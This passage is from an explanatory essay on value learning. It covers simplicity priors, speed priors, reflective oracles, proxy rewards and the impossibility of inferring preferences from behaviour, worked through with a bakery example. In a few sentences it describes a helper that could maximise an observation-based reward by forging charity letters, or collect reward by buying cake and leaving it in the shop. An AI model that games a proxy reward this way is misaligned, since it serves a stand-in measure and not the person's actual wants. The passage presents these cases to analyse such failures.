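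Lazzati and Metelli guard against the worst case because they have no probability distribution over the feasible set. An observer with a sensible distribution could do better than toss a coin at the fruit stall. The universal prior is a distribution over everything a computer can describe, including reward functions.

### Could values be discovered like physical laws?

Around 2015, people interested in AI safety were arguing on internet forums about whether an observer could discover someone's values the way scientists discover physical laws. One argument began with an intelligent alien species whose values and biases are unlike ours. If the aliens cooperated fully and thousands of gifted people studied them for generations, those people would probably arrive at a satisfactory account of what the aliens want. They could then study a second species and a third, and the work would come to resemble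 physics. Solomonoff's theory specifies mathematically how to get from data to physical laws, so a similar specification ought to exist for values. If it does not, outsiders can never know what the aliens value, and by the same reasoning no human can know what another values.

Critics answered that a wrong physical law sooner or later gives a wrong prediction, whereas a wrong account of someone's values may predict everything the person does. Physicists also have rival theories that agree about every possible observation, but they can often leave the choice between them open. A helper has to act on one account or another, so the analogy with physics fails when the helper must choose between accounts that predict the same behaviour.

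Another exchange concerned Christiano's "easy goal inference problem". One participant proposed searching for the simplest combination of a rational agent and a reward function that reproduced the complete table of a person's behaviour. A few lines of mathematics can define a rational agent, and the participant argued that those lines would hardly affect the result with practically unlimited data. The reply was that unlimited data would produce an excellent model of the person's behaviour but would not guarantee that the part labelled "reward function" contained what the person cared about. While writing out the equations, the participant noticed that a reward of 1 in every state could fit if the agent's model of the world accounted for everything else. The participant concluded that the method needed more built-in structure, perhaps a hundred lines.

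They also discussed a test in which a program would watch expert video game players, infer the scoring rule and use it to play better than the experts. The critic agreed that this might succeed, because a scoring rule is short and a simplicity prior would favour it. But success would then depend largely on the prior, and the proposer had argued that the data would make the prior irrelevant.

### Sezener's proposal

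The same idea reached the academic literature in 2015. Four years earlier, Daniel Dewey had described an agent that is uncertain about what it should value and gives each possible reward function a probability. It scores an action by averaging over them:

score(action) = Σ P(R | evidence) × V(action, R), summed over reward functions R

Sotala (2015), in *Desiderata for a model of human values*, considers this a reasonable start but objects that it gives no criteria for judging whether a candidate reward function is correct, and so does not specify P(R | evidence).

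*Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (Sezener, 2015) offered "a general framework to estimate the values of a human given its behavior". In Sotala's description, the framework treats a person as an agent that interacts with an environment to maximise a sum of rewards, which a program, p_R, generates from the person's observations. The learner uses Solomonoff's prior to find the most probable p_R given the entire history of the person's actions and observations, a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ. Nobody can exactly compute the equation for the probability that a particular program is the true one, but Sotala notes that it might be possible to approximate it and use the result in an agent like Dewey's.

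Sotala knew of no other paper that had tried to propose a model of human values for AI safety engineering. In a later paper, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), Sotala listed Sezener's proposal among several that did not yet satisfactorily define human values.

The framework equates a person's values with that person's reward function, and it assumes that a single, distinct process, p_R, generates all the rewards. Sezener defended this as "a reasonable assumption from a neuroscientific point of view", since brain areas such as the striatum generate all reward signals. Sotala found it too simple at first sight, because there is evidence that the brain has several systems for valuing things. But p_R can be as complicated as necessary, so it could represent their combined output. The framework also seems to treat p_R as fixed over the whole history, which is doubtful for real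 people, whose values change.

### Weighing rewards against choices

Bayes' rule shows what a simplicity prior would do for someone who fits these assumptions. Give every reward function R the prior weight 2^(−K(R)). After observing the person's choices,

P(R | choices) ∝ 2^(−K(R)) × P(choices | R)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The second factor requires a planner. *Agents and Devices* (2018), a paper on how to tell whether a system is pursuing goals, uses one that takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise slips. When there are only two options, a slip means taking the worse one. If the options are equally good, suppose that the person takes each half the time. For a reward function that ranks one option above the other on all of n occasions, with m slips among them,

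P(choices | R) = (1 − ε)^(n − m) × ε^m

Taking −log₂ of both factors turns the comparison into a sum of lengths:

total bits = K(R) + (n − m) × log₂(1/(1 − ε)) + m × log₂(1/ε)

The reward function with the smallest total is the most probable. If the woman takes the option she prefers 95% of the time, each preferred choice adds 0.074 bits to the total and each slip adds 4.32 bits. Under the reward function that is zero everywhere, she is always indifferent, so every choice adds exactly 1 bit.

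If her actual reward function takes 200 bits more to describe than "zero everywhere", the prior favours zero everywhere by 2^200 to 1. Each choice reduces that advantage by 0.714 bits on average, so after 280 choices with 14 slips the two are equally probable.

| Reward function | Extra bits of description | Bits for 280 choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 280 | 280 |
| What she wants | 200 | 80 | 280 |

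At one choice per open evening, this takes 56 weeks, give or take about a month depending on when the slips happen. Another 14 choices bring the odds to about 1,000 to 1 in favour of her actual wants. If she were less decisive and took her preferred option only 60% of the time, each choice would provide 0.029 bits, and the observer would need nearly 6,900 choices, or more than 26 years of open evenings.

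Under Ng and Russell's condition, a reward function either makes the behaviour optimal or does not, and a reward of zero everywhere always does. The zero function is also about as short as a reward function can be, so a simplicity prior combined with that condition alone would favour it however much behaviour was observed. A model that allows for slips lets the evidence count against the zero function, because under that model an indifferent person would choose at random, and the observed person's choices are too regular for that.

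The observer doesn't need to know in advance how often she slips, because the observer can average over possible values of ε, as *Agents and Devices* does. Giving equal probability to every slip rate from 0 to 50% adds only about 4 bits to the total for her wants, equivalent to six more evenings of observation. If the average gives equal probability to every rate from 0 to 100%, it includes someone who nearly always takes the worse option, and the sign-flipped pair then fits as well as her actual wants do.

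When the model of error is right, pursuing an inferred goal can produce better behaviour than the behaviour it was inferred from. In the calculation above, the observer recognises the 14 slips as slips and does not copy them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes how Abbeel and colleagues (2007) taught a program acrobatic helicopter flight by having it observe a human pilot, and how the program eventually flew better than the pilot.

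### Which rivals the prior removes

The universal prior is most useful against reward functions with needless exceptions. One such function might match what the woman wants on every evening up to next Tuesday and reverse it afterwards. None of her past choices would count against it. But if the exception takes 20 bits to describe, the prior makes this function about a million times less likely than the same function without the exception. There are infinitely many such reward functions, and an observer who treated them all as equally likely could never predict what she would want tomorrow.

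Doubling all of a rational person's rewards takes only a few extra bits, so the prior does little to separate the doubled version from the original. This matters only when someone has to weigh her wants against another person's, because observing her choices does not reveal whether a reward of 6 is worth as much to her as it is to the other person.

Shaped rewards fall between these cases. If the function h takes 30 bits to describe, the altered reward function is usually about 30 bits longer, which makes it about a billion times less likely under the prior. Sometimes, though, the altered version is shorter. The woman may enjoy cake only when she eats it at home, but "6 for buying cake" could be shorter than a rule about eating, because buying is already one of the listed actions. The prior then favours the rule about buying. A helper that follows this rule will serve her well as long as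 she eats every cake she buys. If the helper can buy cake and leave it in the shop, the rule will still give it the full reward.

### When a shorter goal fits equally well

The rule about buying is a *proxy*, a reward function that differs from the person's real one but fits every observed choice equally well. Another proxy is that the woman wants cake only if it was baked that day. The bakery sells nothing older, so "she wants cake" and "she wants fresh cake" give each observed choice the same probability. If the condition about freshness takes 10 bits to describe, the prior favours plain cake by 2^10, or 1,024, to 1, and fifty years of these observations would not change the odds.

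Then a supermarket opens on her route, selling cheaper day-old cake. Fresh cake is worth 6 to her, the saving is worth 1, and day-old cake is worth nothing, so she would rather pay more at the bakery. A helper that buys her day-old cake leaves her 5 worse off each evening, or 25 over a week of open evenings. An agent of Dewey's kind would still go to the supermarket. It considers the possibility that she wants fresh cake, but a gain of 1 with a weight of 1,024 outweighs a loss of 5 with a weight of 1. The possible loss would have to be more than 1,024 times the possible gain to change its decision.

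The observer could discover the mistake quickly by letting her do the shopping. The probability that she passes the supermarket and buys at the bakery is 95% if she wants fresh cake and 5% if she wants any cake, so each evening she does this multiplies the odds in favour of fresh cake by 19. Three such evenings multiply them by 6,859, which turns odds of 1,024 to 1 that she wants any cake into nearly 7 to 1 that she wants fresh cake. But if the helper has taken over the shopping, those evenings never happen. Everitt and colleagues make the general point that data collected before an agent starts work may not describe the situations it meets later, and that it may be better for the agent to keep learning from people as it acts.

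Some distinctions come up only when the world changes unexpectedly. Sotala's example is American law, which traditionally held that a landowner controlled the space above the land "to an indefinite extent, upwards". Before there were aircraft, a rule with a height limit would have given practically the same verdicts, but a simplicity prior would have favoured the unlimited rule because it was shorter, with no height to specify. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. In Sotala's view, a model that records people's preferences without their reasons could not have produced this judgement.

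*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) traces the difficulty to the form of the model. A utility function can record that someone values A more than B, but not whether they value A because they expect it to contribute to B. If a woman buys cake, the utility assigned to the purchase doesn't show whether she wants the cake itself or the chat with the baker. If she wants the chat, having cake delivered gives her nothing, even if the utility function accurately matched her past choices.

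We should expect proxies of this kind in general, because the real reward function ranks first only if no shorter one fits the evidence equally well. A two-way choice provides at most 1 bit of evidence against indifference (a reward of zero everywhere), so a reward function that takes n bits more to describe must explain at least n choices to overtake it. If a person's values took a million bits more to describe than indifference, an observer would need about 1.4 million choices at a slip rate of 5%, or 38 years of observation at a hundred choices a day. Until then, and perhaps long after, the leading candidate would be simpler than the person's real values.

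## 2015 onward: where the computability and environment assumptions fail for people

Even when the planner is known, using the universal prior to infer a person's goals assumes that the observer can compute the prior or something close to it, and that the hypotheses include the true account of the person and their surroundings. It also assumes that the person knows how the environment works and that there is a definite boundary between person and environment. Theorists can stipulate these conditions for an ideal agent, but the conditions fail for people, and some of the failures are much more serious than others.

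### Charging for time as well as length

One remedy for the uncomputability of Solomonoff's prior is to ignore every program that takes more than t steps, but then someone has to fix the limit in advance, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) points out. Levin's alternative, set out in his 1984 paper *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, adds the two costs together:

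Kt(x) = min over programs p that print x of [ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x)]

Here ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time adds as much to Kt as one extra bit of program. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) gives the example of a very short program that runs for a million years. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, that program's running time adds about 75 bits to Kt, compared with 30 bits for a program that finishes in one second.

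Unlike K, Kt is computable. A search can proceed in phases, with phase i running every program of ℓ ≤ i bits for 2^(i−ℓ) steps. Kt(x), rounded up, is the number of the first phase in which some program prints x. The first k phases take 2^(k+1) × (k − 1) + 2 steps in total. At a billion steps a second, the search finds every string with Kt up to 40 bits in about a day, but takes about 4,300 years to reach 60 bits. The woman's reward function took 200 bits more than indifference, far beyond what this search could cover.

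Jürgen Schmidhuber built a prior on this search in 2002 and named it the *speed prior*. In *The New AI*, he describes it as resting on the fastest way of describing an object instead of the shortest. He required that everything that takes longer than t steps to compute should have a total probability of at most some constant divided by t. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that his prior equals the following sum, up to a constant factor, and proposed a variant:

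S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

Both sums run over the programs whose output begins with x. Without the division by t, the second sum would be Solomonoff's M. In the table, "quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some power of the sequence's length.

| Prior | What it provably learns to predict | Time needed to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| M | Any computable source | No algorithm exists |
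| S_Kt | Sources, including random ones, whose probabilities a program can estimate quickly | Doubly exponential in the length of the sequence |
| S_Fast | Sequences without randomness that a program can print quickly | Exponential in the length of the sequence |

Schmidhuber's prior, S_Fast, takes less computation but has no useful guarantee for behaviour that looks random. If the woman buys cake at random on 80% of open evenings, recording her choices takes an average of 0.72 bits an evening, and S_Fast counts those bits twice. The known limit on its extra loss therefore grows by about 0.72 bits every evening, which is no better than having no limit. Filan and colleagues suspect that no good limit exists. With S_Kt, the extra loss over n evenings grows no faster than √(n log n), so the average extra loss per evening shrinks to zero.

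For an observer interested in wants, a charge for time also changes which explanations come first. A planner that tries out every sequence of 50 yes-or-no decisions can be a very short program, but it has 2^50 sequences to check, which costs at least 50 bits under Kt. A rule of thumb that takes 30 more bits to write and runs almost instantly would beat it by at least 20 bits. This seems a point in Kt's favour, since the woman makes up her mind at the counter in a few seconds. But one bit per doubling is only a convention, and *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* describes a continuum of other exchange rates between length and time. At half a bit per doubling, the exhaustive planner pays 25 bits for its search and wins by 5. The observer has thus swapped an uncomputable prior for a computable one with an additional arbitrary setting. (Nor does a time limit remove the degenerate pairs.)

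In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of intelligent agents, notes that such limits usually lead to agents that are computable but far too slow. Faster methods exist for some narrower priors, such as those over environments with few states. According to Kosoy, those priors assume that no mistake is irreversible, usually contain nothing like Occam's razor, and cannot represent anything as complicated as the real world.

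### A computable person is not an ideal reasoner

The convergence theorem assumes that a computable source generates the data. This is plausible for people, since they are physical objects and nobody has found a physical process that does what no computer could do. Levin postulated a version of this: if a physical process produces a sequence with a short mathematical definition, the sequence also has a program of about the same length. If he is right, M will eventually predict the woman's evenings well.

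If physics is computable, a person cannot reason perfectly about every computable world the way AIXI does, because AIXI is not computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that no program is guaranteed to settle on AIXI's exact choices, however long it runs, but that some programs eventually get within any chosen margin of the best possible result. As with approximations to M, nobody can tell when a program has got that close.

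An observer who confuses the two claims will mistake ignorance for desire. Suppose the bakery halves its prices whenever the day of the month is a prime number. An ideal reasoner would spot the rule within a few months and buy a second slice on cheap days to eat the next day. The woman never notices and buys one slice every evening. If the observer assumes she reasons ideally, he will take her failure to stock up as evidence that she doesn't mind paying double. He can correct this by modelling her as a planner with limited powers of inference, but then someone has to decide what those limits are.

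### People who predict one another

Ideal reasoners run into difficulty when they have to predict each other. Suppose the baker marks down the cake only on evenings when the woman seems likely to stay away, and she has to decide whether to make a detour to the shop without knowing the price. She wants to come only when the cake is marked down, so each tries to predict the other.

Suppose the baker uses Solomonoff's prior over all computable customers, and the woman uses it over all computable bakers. Solomonoff's forecasts are not computable, so neither are the choices of someone who depends on them. Neither person is therefore among the possibilities the other considers. Time limits do not fix this. If both consider only programs that finish within a minute, comparing them all takes more than a minute, so both are still left out. Kosoy describes a related failure, in which Alice simulates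 Bob, who is simulating Alice, and the computation never ends.

In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer said that a player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give some probability to what the other players actually do. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best strategy for a player who considers the whole class. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) recount the slow progress that followed, including several proofs that particular approaches could not work. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published the first general solution in 2016, and the 2025 paper extends and corrects it.

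The solution uses an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. Anyone can ask it whether a given program will print 1 with a probability above some number q, even if that program also consults the oracle. A program could therefore ask whether it will print 1 with a probability above one half, then do the opposite. The oracle avoids this paradox because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly q. The program then prints 1 half the time, which is consistent with both answers. If the stakes are symmetrical, the baker and the woman can reach a similar balance, with markdowns and detours each happening unpredictably on half the evenings. Wyeth and colleagues prove that players of this kind converge on strategies where no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. Given enough time, an ordinary computer can approximate the oracle to any desired accuracy.

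This has a weakness as a model of people. There are many reflective oracles, and Kosoy points out that the solution works only if every agent uses the same one, as though a central authority had designed the agents to be compatible.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses reflective oracles, but its agents predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two identical agents each score 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Under standard game theory, each should defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the other does. An agent that expects its copy to choose as it does compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

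This affects what an observer should conclude about a player's wants. An observer who sees a player cooperate and assumes standard rationality has to explain it by kindness. If the player expects the other to cooperate, defecting would raise the player's payoff by 2 and lower the other's by 3, so the player must value the other's gains at least two-thirds as much as their own. An observer who assumes the player reasons as Meulemans and colleagues describe can explain the same action by pure self-interest.

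A helper faces this problem as soon as it acts on what it has inferred. Once the woman realises that it buys her cake whenever it infers she wants some, she may walk past the bakery for a few evenings to change what it infers. To interpret those evenings correctly, the helper needs a hypothesis in which she is modelling the helper.

If the truth is not among the hypotheses, the harm to prediction is limited, because in the long run M still does nearly as well as any computable forecaster. The harm may be greater when inferring what a person wants, because the weight goes to whichever wrong explanation predicts best, and its reward function need not resemble the person's.

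Some researchers respond by replacing single probabilities with ranges. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that some programs in Solomonoff's mixture stop printing and so make no further predictions. Suppose the mixture gives a probability of 0.4 to a purchase tomorrow and 0.5 to walking past, with the remaining 0.1 belonging to programs that have stopped. If the missing 0.1 is treated as ignorance, the probability of a purchase lies anywhere between 0.4 and 0.5. A cautious helper then plans for whichever value in that range is worse. This makes it less likely to act on false confidence, but it learns nothing more about what the person wants.

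### False beliefs and odd wants

People can also be wrong about ordinary matters, and their behaviour may not reveal it. Suppose again that cake is worth 6 to the woman and that walking past really improves her health. In each row of the table below, she thinks walking past is worth 5, and she chooses the option she thinks best.

| Reading | Value of the health benefit | Chance she gives it | Her feeling about leaving empty-handed | What buying costs her |
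|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is misinformed | 10 | 50% | 0 | 4 |
| She hates leaving a shop empty-handed | 10 | 100% | −5 | 0 |
| She cares less about her health | 5 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Under all three readings, she buys cake every evening without bias or weakness of will. If she is misinformed, a helper should tell her the facts. If she has either of the other two sets of wants, she is already doing what is best for her.

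An odd want can always stand in for a false belief. Let R be the reward function of someone with false beliefs, and let V be the total reward that this person expects from each state. Define a new reward function:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + β × (expected V at the next state according to the person's beliefs − expected V at the next state in fact)

Suppose a second person has the wants R′ and knows the truth. When this person adds the discounted future to R′, the last term cancels, so each action has the same total as it had for the first person, and the two behave identically. For the misinformed woman, the correction to the reward for walking past is 5 − 10 = −5, which gives the second row of the table.

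A simplicity prior does not solve this problem. A short program can calculate R′ from the original wants, the false beliefs and the facts, so the odd-want explanation is never more than a fixed number of bits longer than the false-belief explanation, however many false beliefs the person has. It may well be shorter, because once the observer has described the environment, adding that the person believes the truth about it takes almost no extra bits, whereas each false belief needs its own description. In the bakery, the third row requires neither a false belief nor a dislike of leaving empty-handed, and it could easily be the shortest of the three. The prior would then favour the conclusion that she cares less about her health, even if she has only been misled.

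Rawat and Rust show the size of the problem by counting. Write |S| for the number of states and |A| for the number of actions. The full explanation consists of a discount factor, the rewards and the person's beliefs about what each action leads to, which by their count makes

1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

unknown numbers. The policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1). With two states and two actions, that is 11 unknowns and 2 observed numbers. (A stricter count, which uses the fact that the probabilities in each set add up to 1, still leaves 7 unknowns.) With 100 states and five actions, there are 50,401 unknowns and 400 observed numbers. Nearly all the unknowns are beliefs.

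Economists usually close this gap by assuming *rational expectations*: people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate those beliefs from records of what happened. This rules out the first row of the bakery table by assumption. Rawat and Rust point out that newer inverse reinforcement learning methods that work directly from recorded events implicitly make the same assumption.

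The woman's choices still reveal only the difference in value between actions, not the value of each. If she buys on 80% of open evenings, the standard model of noisy choice implies that buying is worth ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, more to her than walking past, in units set by the amount of noise. An observer who already knows the reward for one "anchor" action in each state, the discount factor and her beliefs can work out the remaining rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read fiction in instalments. Readers can stop at any time, and the researchers gave stopping a reward of zero, which is reasonable because a reader who stops gets nothing more from the story. Other anchors are harder to defend, and a model with the wrong anchor can fit past behaviour perfectly yet give wrong predictions when conditions change.

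When the rewards are known, choices can be used to infer beliefs instead of values. Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied professional tennis players' serves, assuming that a player gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. They inferred what the servers believed about their chances with each direction of serve and concluded that distorted beliefs explained their poor choices. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) recovers beliefs from experiments in which people decide which of two cages a sample came from and earn a known reward for a correct answer. Some randomness in the answers helps, because if people always gave the answer they thought more likely, each answer would show only whether their confidence was above or below 50%. With random errors, the frequency of each answer indicates how confident they were.

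These studies succeed because the rules of tennis or the experimenter's payments settle what counts as winning. Nothing comparable exists for the woman's evenings. Even so, an observer can answer some questions without separating her beliefs from her wants, and Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) that identifies such predictions. If a price rise lowers the value of a slice from 6 to 4, all three readings predict that she will stop buying. Their predictions differ if someone convinces her that walking past is certain to improve her health. If she was misinformed, she will stop buying cake, and on the other two readings she will carry on. So the observer can test for a false belief by correcting it, but if the woman keeps buying, she may have odd wants or may not have believed the correction.

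Rawat and Rust observe that computers now beat every human at chess, so people are evidently not perfect optimisers. A person may fall short because of irrational beliefs or because they cannot work out the best action, and Rawat and Rust add that there has been relatively little work on telling these two causes apart.

### Where the person ends and the world begins

All these calculations treat the woman as a box that receives observations and produces actions, but it is not obvious where the box ends. Suppose her blood sugar drops on the way home and makes cake more tempting. If blood sugar is part of the environment, like the weather, cake might be worth 11 to her when her blood sugar is low. Walking past is worth only 10, so she is right to buy it. If blood sugar is part of her, it belongs to the planner. Cake is then worth 6 all along, low blood sugar makes her overrate it, and each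 purchase is a mistake that leaves her 4 worse off. Both accounts can describe the same body and the same purchases, so where the boundary is drawn partly determines which of her actions count as mistakes.

Kosoy uses the term *Cartesian privilege* for a related defect in AIXI. Physicists call a theory simple when its basic equations are short. AIXI instead measures the simplicity of a rule that connects its own actions to its observations. For a person, that would mean a theory of the colours at each point on the retina, and the laws of physics would look very complicated in those terms. Describing the world from nobody's point of view avoids this, but then the observer has to specify which part of the world is the person being observed. Even with a numbered list of all eight billion people, picking one takes about 33 bits, and the laws of physics do not include such a list.

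The same choice of terms affects which desires look simple. AIXI's goals concern only what it observes, but people care about things they never see, and one of Kosoy's examples is the number of people who suffer from malaria. Suppose the woman gives money each month to a charity that protects children from the disease, and the charity sends her a letter of thanks. In a language for describing her observations, "she wants letters" is short, while "she wants children to be healthy" requires a description of the unobserved world that produces the letters. A simplicity prior over functions of what she observes therefore favours the first explanation.

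One attempted repair translates wants about the world into wants about observations. If U(w) is how good a world w is for her, the translated value of an observation o is

U′(o) = expected value of U(w), given o

Suppose a protected child is worth 10 to her, and each letter means a 90% chance that the charity really protected one, so each letter is worth 9. If the charity is a fraud, each letter still adds 9 to U′ although its real value to her is 0, and a helper that maximised U′ would do well by forging letters. Kosoy objects that this averaging mixes different possible worlds, so a guarantee about U′ need not give a matching guarantee about U in the actual world. Treating goals as functions of observations also makes it hard to compare what two agents want. A helper that sees through a camera has different observations from the woman, so there would be no natural sense in which the two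 could want the same thing.

Wyeth and Hutter have extended AIXI from a reward signal to a much wider class of goals, but these goals still concern the history of the agent's actions and observations, so the children count only through the letters. Kosoy's own approach, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, is an attempt to describe the world without giving any agent a special position. A proposed method for learning a user's values is based on this approach and also uses a measure of how well behaviour serves a goal. Kosoy presents the method as a hypothesis whose theory is still mostly undeveloped.

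### What more computing power would cure

If the observer had a machine that could instantly tell whether any program will ever stop, they could calculate description lengths exactly and Solomonoff's forecasts to any accuracy, and would not need Kt or the speed priors. The size of the problem would also matter less. According to Rawat and Rust, dividing each of d features of a situation into N levels produces N^d states, so ten features with 100 levels each make 10^20, and standard methods have to solve the person's whole planning problem again for every reward function they test. Faster computers and better approximations already help with this problem of size.

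The same machine would only partly solve the grain of truth problem. Its owner could predict any computable person, including one who was modelling the owner by ordinary means. But if the baker and the woman both had such machines, their choices would no longer be computable, even in the usual idealised sense, and each would again fall outside the other's initial hypotheses. They would need either a stronger machine or something like a shared reflective oracle.

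The machine would not help the observer identify beliefs, wants or boundaries. It could calculate exactly how much shorter one row of the bakery table is than another, but all three rows would still predict the same evenings, and the observer would still have to decide whether the woman's blood sugar is part of her. Telling her the truth about cake takes almost no computing power, and her response could provide evidence that can't be calculated from those evenings.

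## 2015 to 2018: why simplicity fails when a person's irrationality is unknown

To do better than copy the woman outside the bakery, a helper needs a model of her mistakes. In 2015, Christiano argued that unlimited data and computing power would not supply one. They would make predictions of her behaviour more accurate, but even a perfectly accurate model would only copy her, mistakes included.

The models of error then in use amounted to some form of random noise. Christiano objected that human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He doubted that describing how people depart from rationality would be any easier than describing everything they do. Asking what the brain is optimising would not help, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which a helper should not pursue on people's behalf. Cognitive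 science might one day supply a better answer, but he thought it more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

A simplicity prior seemed to offer a way round this. The observer could search for the shortest account of a person's wants and errors together, instead of writing down a model of error. Armstrong recalls in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that he first thought description length might help. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017) that it does not. They presented a revised version at a conference in Montréal in December 2018 as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and reworked the proofs again in January 2019.

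### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Someone could know exactly how an agent works and still not know what it wants. Armstrong imagines an agent that repeatedly presses the first of two buttons. If an outsider presses a switch, the agent moves to the second button, and pressing the switch again moves it back. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button, and the switch overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery would. Perhaps it wants to press the second, and the switch frees it from an annoying obligation. Or perhaps it always does what it wants, and the switch changes which button it enjoys. These rules describe the agent completely, but they do not favour any of the three accounts.

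Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalizes this point. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. For example, the claim that the woman wants only to swim to France is compatible with everything she does if her planner has her buy cake whenever the bakery is open, regardless of what she wants.

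Behaviour restricts the planner only slightly more. It rules out a planner only if no reward function could make that planner produce the behaviour. For example, her first purchase rules out a planner that would have her walk past every shop whatever the rewards.

Observation can therefore narrow down the pair of planner and reward function without narrowing down the reward function itself. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a study of donut shops and vegetarian cafes by Evans and colleagues. One result was that either a person's choices were very noisy or the person failed to foresee temptation. The data ruled out some combinations of wants and errors, but each remaining explanation of the errors implied different wants. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise linking the two, which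 here would be an assumption about the planner.

The modest assumption that a learner's average regret shrinks towards zero is enough to find the learner's best action in each state. To estimate the rewards as well, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the learner is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that its probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with the option's value. They can then bound the error in the estimated rewards, and the bound depends on how often the learner visits each state. They add that this assumption does not fit people with limited powers of reasoning, because choosing with exactly those probabilities requires perfect knowledge of each option's value.

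### Half of the greatest possible loss

Armstrong and Mindermann adapted a bound from research on faulty reward signals to show how much harm a wrong reward function could do, which the first theorem doesn't show. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits when it stands in the shower, producing the highest possible reading. The robot cannot tell whether standing in the shower is that valuable or whether the sensor is wrong and the robot should do something else, such as bake cakes.

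Suppose one activity is worth 1 per step and the other 0, and the robot would get the same readings whichever activity was the valuable one. Over 100 steps, a robot that spends 70 steps in the shower and 30 baking earns 70 in one case and 30 in the other, so its regret is either 30 or 70. However the robot divides its time, its earnings in the two cases add up to 100, so no plan can guarantee a regret below 50, half the worst possible regret. Everitt and colleagues proved that this limit holds in general when the agent cannot rule out any reward function or any way of corrupting the signal.

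In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the planner takes the place of the faulty sensor, since it distorts a person's wants before they show up in behaviour. Let a helper follow some policy π, and write V*(R) for the total reward from the best policy for R. Reversing every reward reverses every total, so V(π, −R) = −V(π, R). Adding the regrets under R and under −R makes these terms cancel:

regret(π, R) + regret(π, −R) = V*(R) + V*(−R)

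The right-hand side is the gap between the best and the worst that anyone could do under R, and it does not depend on π. At least one of the two regrets must be half the gap or more. Taking the R with the widest gap gives the bound:

max over R of regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over R and π′ of regret(π′, R)

Suppose R gives the woman 6 for cake and 10 for walking past, so −R gives her −6 and −10. Buying her cake five evenings a week falls 20 short of the best possible weekly total under R and achieves the best total under −R, while the reverse is true of never buying it. Tossing a coin each evening falls 10 short on average under both, and no other policy has a better worst case.

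Since every reward function is compatible with her policy, the bound holds even for a helper that knows exactly what she would do in every situation. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) finds the same factor of one half for smaller sets of candidate reward functions, measuring regret as a share of the value the agent could have attained. Its simplest example has two states and two candidates, each of which rewards time spent in a different state. The best policy alternates between the states and loses half the attainable value under either candidate.

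A similar limit applies to a helper that needs only the right action, not the whole reward function. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that would produce identical records of a person's past but call for different actions. A helper that relies only on those records chooses each action with the same probability in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. More records of the same kind do not help. Direct, reliable statements of preference would help, but to judge a statement reliable, the helper must assume something about how the person's wants turn into speech, which is again an assumption about the planner.

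These are all worst-case bounds, so a good prior could still help. If R were a million times more probable than −R, a helper could reasonably ignore −R. The simplicity prior would be useful if it likewise made the intended pair much more probable than its rivals.

### Three explanations that anyone can build

Anyone who knows the policy π can construct three degenerate pairs from it without learning anything about the person.

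The *indifferent pair* combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with a planner, p_π, that returns π whatever the rewards are. The *greedy pair* uses the planner p_g, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, and the reward function R_π, which gives 1 to the action that π selects and 0 to every other. The *anti-greedy pair* reverses both parts of the greedy pair. In general, −R is R with every reward reversed, and −p is the planner that reverses the rewards it receives before doing what p would do:

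(−p)(R) = p(−R), so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The same equation shows why every compatible pair has a compatible sign-flipped partner. For the woman, the three constructions give the following rewards.

| Pair | Buying, bakery open | Walking past, bakery open | Walking past, bakery shut | How she decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows her habits, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 1 | Picks the highest reward |
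| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | −1 | Picks the lowest reward |

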